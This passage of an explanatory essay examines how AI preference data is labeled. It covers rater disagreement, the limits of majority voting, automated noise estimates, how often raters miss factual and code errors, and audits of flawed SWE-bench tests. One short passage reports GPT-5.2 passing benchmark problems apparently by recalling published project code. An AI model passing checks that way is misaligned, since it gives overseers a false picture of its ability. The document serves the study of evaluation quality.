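*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, treated agreement between raters as a measure of quality and tried to raise it. At least three raters scored each response, and two more were added if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Its screening of raters came largely from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), whose raters finished their training with a test on 35 sample responses.

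The weighted kappa for helpfulness scores was initially 0.465. The team and its contractor then clarified the guidelines on difficult cases, such as how to score a response when the prompt is unclear. The contractor also removed labels from raters it considered "untrusted" or who kept disagreeing with others, and the project kept only the three closest sets of scores for each response. Kappa rose to 0.706. It reached 0.791 after the project dropped the samples on which raters still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In total, the project excluded around half of its labels.

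Some of this improvement would have happened even if the labels were random. If five raters answered a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three closest labels would turn noise into perfect agreement. The effect is smaller on HelpSteer2, which has a five-point scale and used five raters only for disputed responses. But this kind of filter still removes considered dissent as well as careless clicks.

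Wang and colleagues say they didn't set the final threshold any lower partly because raters can differ through subjectivity or individual preference. The clearer guidelines are better evidence of error, because when raters agree after someone explains the task, at least part of their earlier disagreement came from misunderstanding it. But they don't report how much of the rise in agreement came from the guidelines rather than the filters.

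Raters also scored each response for correctness, where taste should matter less. Their initial kappa for correctness was 0.472, hardly better than the 0.465 for helpfulness. Either they often missed mistakes, or their general impression of a response influenced how they judged its correctness. (The two scores have a correlation of 0.94 in the finished dataset.) Both possibilities suggest that questions of fact play a larger part in disagreements about helpfulness than the 24% in the errors row implies.

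To study disagreement, Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs that the final filter had removed. They don't say whether the restored labels include those of untrusted raters. If so, labels that the contractor had already rejected account for some of the 24% of pairs that diverge.

### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also studied what reward models learn from these labels. They trained 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3, once on majority labels and once on separate labels, and tested each model on 500 unseen pairs. For the Bradley–Terry models, they recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever response it preferred, which can't fall below 0.5.

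| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, separate labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better response | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The models scored the two responses about as far apart on divided pairs as on agreed ones. The clearest figures come from a different kind of reward model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly. When trained on merged scores, it put the two responses 1.57 points apart if raters agreed on a preference and 0.86 points apart if most saw a tie. The gap was 1.34 points when raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. A developer looking only at the scores would conclude that one response in such a pair was fairly clearly better.

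Training on separate labels did not solve this, because it made the models less confident about all pairs, including those the annotators agreed on. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap in scores could identify a divided pair. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a divided pair gets a smaller gap than a pair without such a split. Guessing would score 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they were trained on.

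Majority voting is therefore only part of the problem. A model that returns one number per response cannot represent disagreement between raters, as the loss calculation in the first section implied. The study got better results when the model predicted a spread of scores as well as an average. On MultiPref, this raised AUROC to 0.615 without making the model less accurate at predicting which response raters chose. A version that predicted how HelpSteer2's raters would distribute their scores over the five-point scale reached 0.648.

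This result also shows that some of the disagreement depends on the item. If all of it came from random mistakes, those mistakes would be equally likely on every item, and no model could predict from the text which pairs would divide raters. When the researchers applied their model to WildBench, a benchmark built from real user prompts, 21 of the 50 prompts it rated most divisive involved a choice between complying and refusing, and another 8 were underspecified.

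But raters also disagree on hard questions because some of them get the answer wrong, and a model may be able to identify a hard question from its text. So the finding is evidence that random clicking doesn't explain all the disagreement, but it doesn't rule out factual mistakes on hard questions. An AUROC of 0.615 is also only modestly better than chance, so much of the disagreement remains unpredicted.

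### What automated noise estimates measure

Other researchers have tried to measure error by computer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, may have noisy labels, as may 48% of those in SHP, another dataset of human preferences. The same method flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

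These estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels a trained classifier finds surprising. In its basic form the method works like this:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gave it over all the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
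3. Flag an item if the classifier gives a different label a probability above that label's threshold.

No step checks the labels against the facts. Suppose every pair has one long response and one short one, and 70% of raters choose the long one because they like detail. The classifier learns that a long response has a 0.7 chance of being "chosen" and a short one a 0.3 chance. The threshold for "chosen" is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the threshold for "rejected" is the same. A short response that a rater chose has a predicted 0.7 chance of being "rejected", which is above 0.58, so the method flags it, along with every long response that a rater rejected. The estimated noise rate is 30%, although nobody made a mistake.

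If the classifier learns nothing, its probabilities scatter randomly around the thresholds and the method flags about half the labels. An estimate near 50% can therefore mean that raters chose at random, or only that the classifier couldn't predict their choices.

This may help explain why the estimated error rates for HH-RLHF and SHP are so high. Pan and colleagues work with single responses, while those two datasets record comparisons, and they don't say how they converted one into the other. If they counted every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad, a good response that narrowly lost to a better one would look mislabeled. The three datasets with low estimates all come with ratings of individual responses, so they don't have this problem.

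Pan and colleagues' main assumption is that responses with similar meanings should get similar scores. They also list subjective bias as a source of noise, so their definition of noise includes some of what Zhang and colleagues call preference. They report no human check of the flagged samples. Their method can also miss errors that most raters share, because those errors are consistent. If nearly all raters fall for confident false answers, the classifier will learn to predict their labels and will flag the labels of the few raters who weren't fooled.

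*RLTHF* (2025) got a different figure for the same dataset by reversing the human label wherever a model's own preferences disagreed with it. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Systems trained on the reversed labels beat a common baseline by a wider margin than systems trained on the original labels did. That suggests the reversals did more good than harm overall, but it can't show that any particular original label was wrong.

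Comparing reversal with deletion is more informative. Reversing a flagged label should help more than deleting it if the label is simply backwards, because reversal recovers the right answer. But if the label records a minority taste or a near tie, the reversed label is no more correct than the original. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tests both treatments on four datasets, with labels flagged in several ways, including by a language model judge, by reward models trained on the same data, and by a committee of six public reward models using either a unanimous or a majority vote. Across these four methods and four datasets, deletion gave the trained system a higher average score than reversal in 13 of 16 comparisons.

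On HelpSteer2, a system trained on the original labels scored 6.51. Deleting the labels that most of the committee rejected raised the score to 6.83, while reversing them lowered it to 5.46. On HH-RLHF, reversing the labels raised the score from 6.00 to 7.01, though deleting them raised it further, to 7.29. HH-RLHF may contain many backward labels. But Yeh and Li assigned these scores with another reward model, which may share the committee's preferences as well as its ability to judge quality.

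### When a team knows only that raters disagreed

If a team knows only that raters divided on a pair from a general chatbot dataset, differences over style or an unclear prompt are more likely explanations than a fault in one of the responses. On the figures from Zhang and colleagues, the chance that such a fault contributed to the split is about one in seven on MultiPref and one in four on HelpSteer2. Splits with such a fault make up between 5% and 6% of all pairs in both datasets. The team should therefore not presume that the outvoted raters missed something. It should keep their labels and treat the majority label as a record of what most of these raters preferred.

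The true rate of rater error would be higher than those figures if some of the disagreements attributed to verbosity and format came from careless clicks, and lower if most raters saw the faults but weighed them differently.

The odds also depend on the mix of prompts and on what raters were asked to judge. HelpSteer2 tried to exclude prompts that contained code because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them, and the preferences in both datasets concern overall quality. Neither dataset gives a separate rate for questions with a single factual answer, such as a date, so a team that knows an item is of this kind has information that these averages don't reflect.

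## Does a majority of raters get facts right?

The argument for voting is simpler for facts than for overall preference. The claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 is false whether or not raters like the answer that contains it. If raters split over whether it is true, some of them are wrong, and a developer has no reason to preserve their mistake as a point of view.

When raters disagree about a fact, the majority may be wrong. How often it is depends largely on the task. Majorities do fairly well when raters judge a short claim with evidence in front of them. They do badly when raters have to notice an error in a long answer, because most raters miss it and the few who report it are usually right.

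### Raters miss more errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check chatbot responses for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The prompts were requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four raters gave each response a yes-or-no label for each kind of error, and the most common label became the final one.

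Raters agreed least about facts. On Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected score similar to kappa, agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Raters can recognize a refusal by reading the response, but checking a fact takes more work, even with Wikipedia or Google, which they were told to use.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the difference. To test attention, the researchers included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these lower than the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked these responses as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression of a response seems to have influenced how they judged its facts.

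In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain style or an authoritative, persuasive one. Raters didn't see these instructions. The researchers themselves then checked 300 examples, in these and other styles, for each kind of error. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to raters | Responses with a factual error, according to the researchers |
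|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported factual errors at a little over half the researchers' rate when responses were cautious, but at less than a tenth of that rate when responses were assertive. Condorcet's arithmetic does not hold when raters share an error like this. A confident tone pushes many of them towards the same wrong label, and taking the most common label did not remove the error.

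The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard. The researchers knew what they were testing and describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. Their percentages also rest on only about 50 to 60 responses per tone, so the apparent rise in true errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but raters may well still have the same weakness.

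The same weakness affects preference labels. When a separate group of raters scored overall quality, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal did. Responses that seemed more assertive also got higher scores (correlation 0.68). A majority vote between a confident wrong response and a hesitant correct one may therefore train the reward model to favour the wrong one.

### Finding an error and judging one

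A guide for raters in a study of medical chatbots includes a response about killing a parasite in pork. The response recommends freezing the meat for 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F or 20 days at 5°F. The times get longer as the temperature drops, when they should get shorter. A rater who is skimming will probably accept the figures because they look official, but almost anyone can see the problem once somebody points it out.

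The problem with that claim is hard to notice, even though raters can easily judge the claim once it is pointed out. If a team shows five raters the claim and asks whether the times make sense, all five labels are votes on the same question. If it shows them the whole response and asks whether they see any errors, a "no" may mean that the rater checked the freezing times or that the rater never thought about them. When one rater reports the error and four report nothing, the result looks like a 4–1 vote that the response is correct, but the four may not have examined the claim, in which case none of them voted against the report.

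The guide comes from *Beyond Majority Vote*, in which Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how often raters miss such errors. They collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into short sections at line breaks. The first-pass raters were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. Most responses were reviewed by at least two of them.

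The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that all the raters agreed contained a factual claim. Raters disagreed about whether 402 of these contained an error. They agreed about the other 1,339, and found an error in only six of those.

Cecil and Freedman then asked the language model GPT-5 to look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no first-pass rater had. With the disputed sections and a few others, this made 834 sections for adjudication. One group of adjudicators were general practitioners, who judged from their own knowledge and then read the earlier reviewers' comments. The other group were fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence. The general practitioners found an error in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

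A single first-pass rater caught only about 20% of the errors, whether the doctors or the fact-checkers were the judges. But when a rater did report an error, the doctors confirmed it 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75% of the time, so a report was much better evidence than the lack of one.

Given these figures, majority voting is a poor way to detect errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses contain an error. Each of five raters independently catches 20% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct responses, rates close to those in the study.

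| Raters who must report an error | Faulty responses caught, out of 200 | Sound responses flagged, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| At least three (a majority) | 12 | 0 |
| At least two | 53 | 3 |
| At least one | 134 | 77 |

A majority vote almost never marks a sound response as wrong, but it misses 188 of the 200 faulty ones. If the team instead checks every response that at least one rater flagged, it has 211 to check, and 134 of them contain an error. The check is necessary because more than a third of the flagged responses are sound. This approach still misses 66 errors, and would miss more if raters tended to overlook the same ones. Adding raters would make the majority vote catch even fewer errors, because each rater is more likely to miss an error than to catch it.

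The same study shows that raters' agreement can be a very misleading answer key. About 90% of GPT-5's reports were correct when judged against the adjudicators' verdicts. If the researchers had kept only the sections on which first-pass raters agreed, just 2% would have counted as correct, and a developer would have rejected a useful tool because it seemed to raise false alarms.

GPT-5 had an advantage in this comparison because its own reports helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. To test this, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again and also tried Gemini 3.5 Flash. In these runs, the models still caught roughly 60% to 75% of the known errors, far more than a single human rater. A team that relied on a model alone would still lose some errors that people had found, because the models missed them.

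### How far to trust the adjudicators

First-pass raters missed some errors that their instructions didn't require them to check for. They didn't need to verify citations, but adjudicators could count a false citation as a minor error. Reviewers' comments mentioned citations in about a fifth of the sections where adjudicators confirmed an error. The dataset also contains more errors than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers had one model write 140 of the responses from a prompt designed to introduce a mistake.

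The doctors' total needs particular caution. They found an error in 65% of cases on their first reading and in another 20% after seeing the earlier comments, which the instructions asked them to assume were correct. The extra 20% therefore shows how serious the doctors thought the reported problems would be if they were real, but it doesn't confirm that they were. The fact-checkers provide better evidence because they had to look for a source, and they still found errors in 71% of the sections.

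Adjudicators also disagreed with each other. When two doctors judged the same section, they reached different verdicts 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers did so 33% of the time. Cecil and Freedman can't tell how much of this disagreement came from mistakes and how much from real differences of judgment, so they treat adjudication as another source of evidence rather than the final truth.

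These problems make the 20% figure less certain, but they don't make the majority vote reliable. The true figure could be lower, since adjudicators saw only 35 of the more than 900 sections that neither the raters nor GPT-5 had flagged. The researchers found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an independent dataset of medical answers. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original raters had passed, and found an error in 78% of them. Some of those errors were minor or outside what MedExpert was meant to label, but others could have harmed a patient, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

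Expertise alone was not enough to catch most errors. Among the first-pass raters, the medical professionals caught only 11% to 12% of errors, compared with 22% to 23% for the students and 35% to 37% for the AI researchers. The groups saw different sections, so these rates aren't directly comparable. The students and researchers also had to find at least one source for each response, while the medical professionals did not. A doctor who judges a plausible answer from memory may catch fewer errors than a non-expert who has to look something up.

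### Label errors that survived a majority vote

Raters have an easier task when they are given the evidence. In a factual-consistency dataset, each item pairs a source text with a generated sentence or summary, and the label records whether the source supports it, so raters don't need to know whether the generated text is true.

Even here, majority labels can be wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) took 160 items from each of four such datasets and had several language models label them again. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either answer and then discussed any differences. They overturned between 6% and 21% of all the sampled labels, depending on the dataset.

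| Dataset | Task | Labels found to be wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue based on a source text | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | News summaries | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The labels in BEGIN and MNBM, the two datasets with the most errors, were majority votes of three raters who had trained for the task in two pilot studies. The reported chance-corrected agreement for both was about 0.7, which many teams would accept. So neither training nor reasonable agreement guaranteed correct labels.

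Some of these mistakes were reports of errors that did not exist. In one BEGIN item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated reply was "She is the nominee in 2016." The reply was originally labeled as unsupported, although the source plainly supported it. Rejecting a response whenever somebody reports an error would repeat such mistakes unless someone checked the report.

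The researchers' disagreements illustrate how hard it is to find errors. They initially agreed on 76% of the items they judged, and on 93% after discussion. Of the labels they changed in discussion, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". On these items, one researcher had found a discrepancy that the other had missed. A vote would have ended in a tie, but discussion let one show the other the evidence.

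These error rates probably leave out some mistakes, because nobody rechecked an item if the models agreed with its original label. If the models and the original raters misread a sentence in the same way, nobody would have caught the error.

Nahum and colleagues also hired ordinary crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three raters for each of 400 items. The raters' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07, and their majority labels were close to random relative to the corrected labels, even after the researchers had rejected almost half of the submitted work for problems such as meaningless or copied explanations. Among the items all three raters called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. If raters do little better than guess, a team needs to recruit or train better ones before it chooses a voting rule.

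### When raters judge a claim with evidence beside it

Voting does best on a task that spares raters most of the searching. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave crowdworkers in the United States 120 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, 20 at each of six levels from "Pants on Fire" (the most blatant falsehoods) to "True". Five raters judged each statement next to a list of search results. One group could open the full web pages, while another could open summaries written by a language model.

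Individual raters chose the same level as PolitiFact 31% of the time in both groups. Taking the most common answer raised this to 42% with full pages and 38% with summaries, so the vote still missed the exact level more than half the time. Random guessing would match about 17% of the time.

Exact agreement on a six-level scale is a strict test, though. A majority that calls a "Mostly True" statement "Half True" has made a smaller mistake than one that calls it "False". It is more useful for a developer to know how often raters confuse the two ends of the scale. For statements that PolitiFact had placed in the two lowest or two highest levels, 15.5% of individual judgments put the statement at the opposite end. The majority made this mistake on only 5 of the 80 statements, or about 6%. With summaries, voting reduced the rate from 17% to 9%.

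Individually, the five people were often slightly wrong and occasionally very wrong, but their majority was seldom very wrong. The sample is small, but this is how voting should work when raters judge the same claim and many of their mistakes differ.

The vote did worse on claims that mix truth and falsehood. When raters had full pages, the majority rated half of the "Mostly False" statements as "Half True" or better. Such statements often contain something accurate, and a rater has to decide how much the inaccurate part matters. A team would probably get clearer answers by splitting each statement into separate claims.

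Roitero and colleagues also found that about 85% of participants clicked no further than the first link. Like the jurors in Dietrich and List's theorem, they probably relied on much the same evidence, so improving their sources may help more than adding raters.

### One question with two right answers

Some disagreements that look factual come from the wording of the question. If raters are asked when Malaysia became independent, one may answer 1957 and another may answer 1963. The Federation of Malaya became independent from Britain in 1957. In 1963 it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, and British rule in those three territories ended. Both raters know the history but are thinking of different events.

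The question doesn't say which event it means, so a 3–2 vote for 1957 would show only that more of these raters had Malaya in mind. It wouldn't make 1963 a mistake, and a historian couldn't give a single right date either.

The disagreement ends once the question is precise. "When did the Federation of Malaya become independent?" has the answer 1957, and "When was Malaysia formed?" has the answer 1963. Anyone who still gives a different year has made an error, which a vote can help correct. Even the ambiguous question has wrong answers. A response that says 1965, the year Singapore left Malaysia, is wrong on both readings.

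A developer can't rewrite an ambiguous question that a user has already asked, but can ask raters to judge whether each response gives a correct date for the event it describes. If one response says that Malaya became independent in 1957 and the other says that Malaysia was formed in 1963, both are correct. Raters may still prefer one, perhaps because it explains the ambiguity, but that preference is no longer a judgment about which response has the facts right.

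More precise wording won't settle a question when the evidence is divided. Cecil and Freedman give raters the example of how long the flu virus survives on surfaces, which some reliable sources put at up to 24 hours and others at 48 or more. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines have a separate label for claims that the medical community disputes. Using that label is more accurate than letting five raters choose between the two figures, since a vote can't resolve the dispute.

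### When to vote, check a report or ask an expert

A majority vote is suitable when each rater judges the same precise claim, has evidence that can settle it, and is right more often than not. A claim about the year the Berlin Wall fell meets these conditions if the team shows raters the claim and a reliable source. The team can check how often each rater is right by using similar claims whose answers it already knows. When the conditions hold, most remaining disagreement will come from slips and misreadings, which three or five votes can often correct.

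A team that asks raters to look for errors in a full response should check every reported error instead of taking a majority vote. Raters need to quote the claim they think is wrong and explain why, so the checker can go straight to it. A confirmed error should count against the response no matter how many raters missed it, but a report should not count if the evidence supports the original claim.

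Language models can also help find wrong labels. When the models used by Nahum and colleagues were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. Such labels are worth rechecking, but if the researchers had changed them all automatically, about a third of the changes would have been mistakes.

Checking raters' error reports can't reveal errors that nobody noticed, so the team should also check a random sample of responses that every rater passed. If many of these contain errors, the label "no error reported" is too weak to use as evidence that a response is true.

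Some items need an expert because the available sources conflict or a non-specialist can't interpret them. A mistaken label about a drug dose may also do enough harm to justify expert review even when raters agree. Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 an hour and fact-checkers $30. Because experts are expensive, it makes sense to send them a specific claim with the evidence already collected and give them time to research it. Asking for a quick opinion on a whole response would waste much of their expertise, as the medical professionals' low detection rate suggests.

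If two experts disagree, they should compare their evidence before anyone adds a third vote, because one may have found something the other missed. If they still disagree, the team should record the claim as unresolved and keep it out of any training data meant to teach factual accuracy.

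## Should raters vote on whether code is correct?

Developers can usually run a program to check whether it does what the prompt asked. But a preference between two programs also involves judging whether the prompt was clear and whether the code is well written, and running the code can't settle either question.

### Two votes for a function that fails

Suppose the prompt is "Write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty." The two responses are:

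```python
# Response A
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

# Response B
def average(numbers):
    t = 0
    c = 0
    for x in numbers:
        t = t + x
        c = c + 1
    if c == 0:
        return 0
    return t / c
```

Two of three raters prefer program A to program B because they can see at a glance what A does. But the majority has picked the incorrect program, because A divides by zero and stops with an error when given an empty list. B returns 0, as the prompt required.

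When raters vote on whether code is correct, they are predicting how it will behave. Running the code shows its actual behavior, so a valid test overrides the vote, however many raters agree.

The difficulty is deciding whether a test is "valid". If the prompt had asked only for "the average of a list of numbers", a test that expects 0 for an empty list would be unfair. Many programmers would want an error, since an empty list has no average, and the `mean` function in Python's statistics module raises one. A person has to decide what the prompt requires before using the test to settle whether the code is correct.

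If the prompt had ruled out empty lists, both programs would be correct, and the 2–1 vote for A would be reasonable evidence about which one people find easier to read.

A failed test is also stronger evidence than a passed one. One valid failure proves that a program is wrong, but A passes any test that uses a non-empty list of ordinary numbers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, gives a more serious example. A user asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT wrote one that checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". The function accepts "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd", so it would pass two obvious tests, but it would also open "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", which is in a different folder. A rater who notices this should propose that path as a new test, because the result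 will persuade people who would not be persuaded by a dissenting vote.

### How often developers pick the right program

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured how accurate a vote is when the right answer is already known. They hired 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of experience, and had three judge each pair of programs. In every pair, one program was better by an objective check. For correctness, the worse program had failed a test. For speed, the researchers counted processor instructions, and for security they used a static analyzer, which scans code for known weaknesses without running it.

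The study reports accuracies of 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for speed and 59.7% for security, but it counts each undecided pair as half right. Separating those pairs out gives a clearer picture:

| Question | Vote picked the right program | No clear winner | Vote picked the wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Which is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
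| Which is more secure? | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |

When the vote picked a winner on correctness, it was right 93% of the time. Developers can therefore be fairly reliable judges of short programs, especially since they could test these by hand. But the vote failed to identify the working program in about a quarter of pairs, and voting on all three questions took an average of 23 minutes of developers' time per pair.

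The security result is more worrying because the developers usually saw no difference between a program with a known weakness and a repaired version, yet none reported low confidence. Static analyzers can raise false alarms, so some of these ties may have been reasonable. But several language models picked the repaired version more than 95% of the time, which suggests that a judge who knew what to look for could see the difference.

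McAleese and colleagues found that experienced raters also miss many bugs in longer reviews. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and had other contractors review it. The reviewers came from the pool that labels ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still caught substantially fewer bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticize code. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

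The inserted bugs were harder to find than the errors raters had already caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers, so the study doesn't show how often raters miss a typical bug. The contractors who inserted the bugs were also supposed to check that a model missed each one at least once in three attempts, so the bugs weren't chosen to suit the models.

How often experts agree depends a lot on what they judge. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Depending on the pair, two experts chose the same label for 48% to 75% of the comments. McAleese and colleagues found higher agreement when they described a known bug to raters and asked whether a review had mentioned it. Judging a reported bug is easier than finding one, as is also true of factual errors.

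### What help from a model changes

Raters who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than raters working alone. They also reported more nitpicks and imaginary bugs, though fewer than the model did by itself. Raters often rejected some of the model's comments, but they also often left comments unchanged. If three raters start from the same model-written review, a mistake in it can become the majority view.

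In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed raters two solutions to a competitive programming problem, only one of which had passed the problem's tests. Raters had 20 minutes to identify that solution without running any code, although running the tests would have given them the answer. They did worse on harder problems, and comments from an early critic model didn't help significantly.

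*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a similar limit from an experiment with 29 developers. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review found a larger number of minor problems than those who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones.

Models have improved a lot since then. Yang, He and colleagues (*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, 2026) tested automated reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best system, based on Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its five most serious findings 71.9% of the time. A model from five months earlier reached 47.7%.

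Half of those changes contained bugs that people had found only after accepting the change into the project. The best system caught 64.2% of these bugs, so modern models can find many bugs that the original developers missed. But Yang and colleagues measured only whether a system found the known bug, so the result doesn't show how many of its other findings were false. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project. The experiment didn't test whether raters make better decisions with this help, and the results from 2024 don't show whether they do with current models.

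### Why OpenAI let one developer overrule two

Tests depend on the judgment of whoever writes them, so a team also needs a way to find bad ones. The best-documented attempt concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to fix the bug. The benchmark then grades the fix by running tests from the project's original repair, which the model hasn't seen.

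Some of these tests reject good solutions. One reported problem was that an option called `copy` had no effect. To pass the test, a model had to produce a warning with the exact wording the project's maintainers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model couldn't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 for unclear descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions, with 2 or 3 meaning that the problem was unfit for use. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels rather than taking a majority vote, so a single developer could remove a problem that the other two considered fine. OpenAI explained that people easily miss such faults and that the faults can be ambiguous.

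To see why this suits a screen for defects, suppose that half of 1,000 problems are flawed. Each developer notices 60% of the flawed problems and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones, and one developer's errors are independent of another's.

| Rule | Flawed problems kept | Sound problems kept | Flawed share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove if at least two of three object | 176 | 470 | 27% |
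| Remove if anyone objects | 32 | 307 | 9% |

The stricter rule discards another 163 sound problems but leaves a much cleaner set. This was worthwhile for OpenAI because it needed only 500 problems, and each flawed one it kept would make capable models look worse than they were. In the actual screening, developers flagged 38.3% of problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% in total, leaving about 540, and acknowledged that it had probably removed too many.

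The rule depends on one kind of mistake being much less serious than the other. No similar rule works when raters choose between programs A and B, because neither choice is more cautious than the other.

### The flaws that three developers missed

Even this strict rule let many bad tests through. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description.

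In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another, the original repair had fixed three separate faults and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Still, the auditors found flaws in 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 even if all the others are sound. All 82 had passed the 2024 screening. The auditors also had more reason to recheck objections than the 2024 screeners did. A false alarm in the audit would have inflated the published error rate, while one in the screening only removed a usable problem.

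Bad tests can also reward the wrong programs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In its reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the project had introduced in a later version, which suggests that it remembered the published code. Preference labels based on such tests would favour a response that happened to match a hidden detail over one that did what the user asked.

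OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents reviewed the flagged problems and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem, and this process found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

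Some of these tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers flagged this fault more than any other, in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

OpenAI has an interest in the result, since its models look better if their failures are the benchmark's fault. However, an independent audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also found that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

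These error rates are a reason not to trust tests just because they come with a dataset, but they don't make voting on programs a better method. In most of the bad tests, what the project's developers meant to check didn't match the prompt. A team can avoid much of this by writing its tests directly from the prompt. Engineers can find any remaining mismatch by comparing the tests with the prompt, but a vote on which program looks better wouldn't reveal it.

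### When both programs work

Once two programs pass valid tests, the remaining disagreement is often about taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experts 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in comments, readability, computational complexity or how much they split the work into separate functions. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other.

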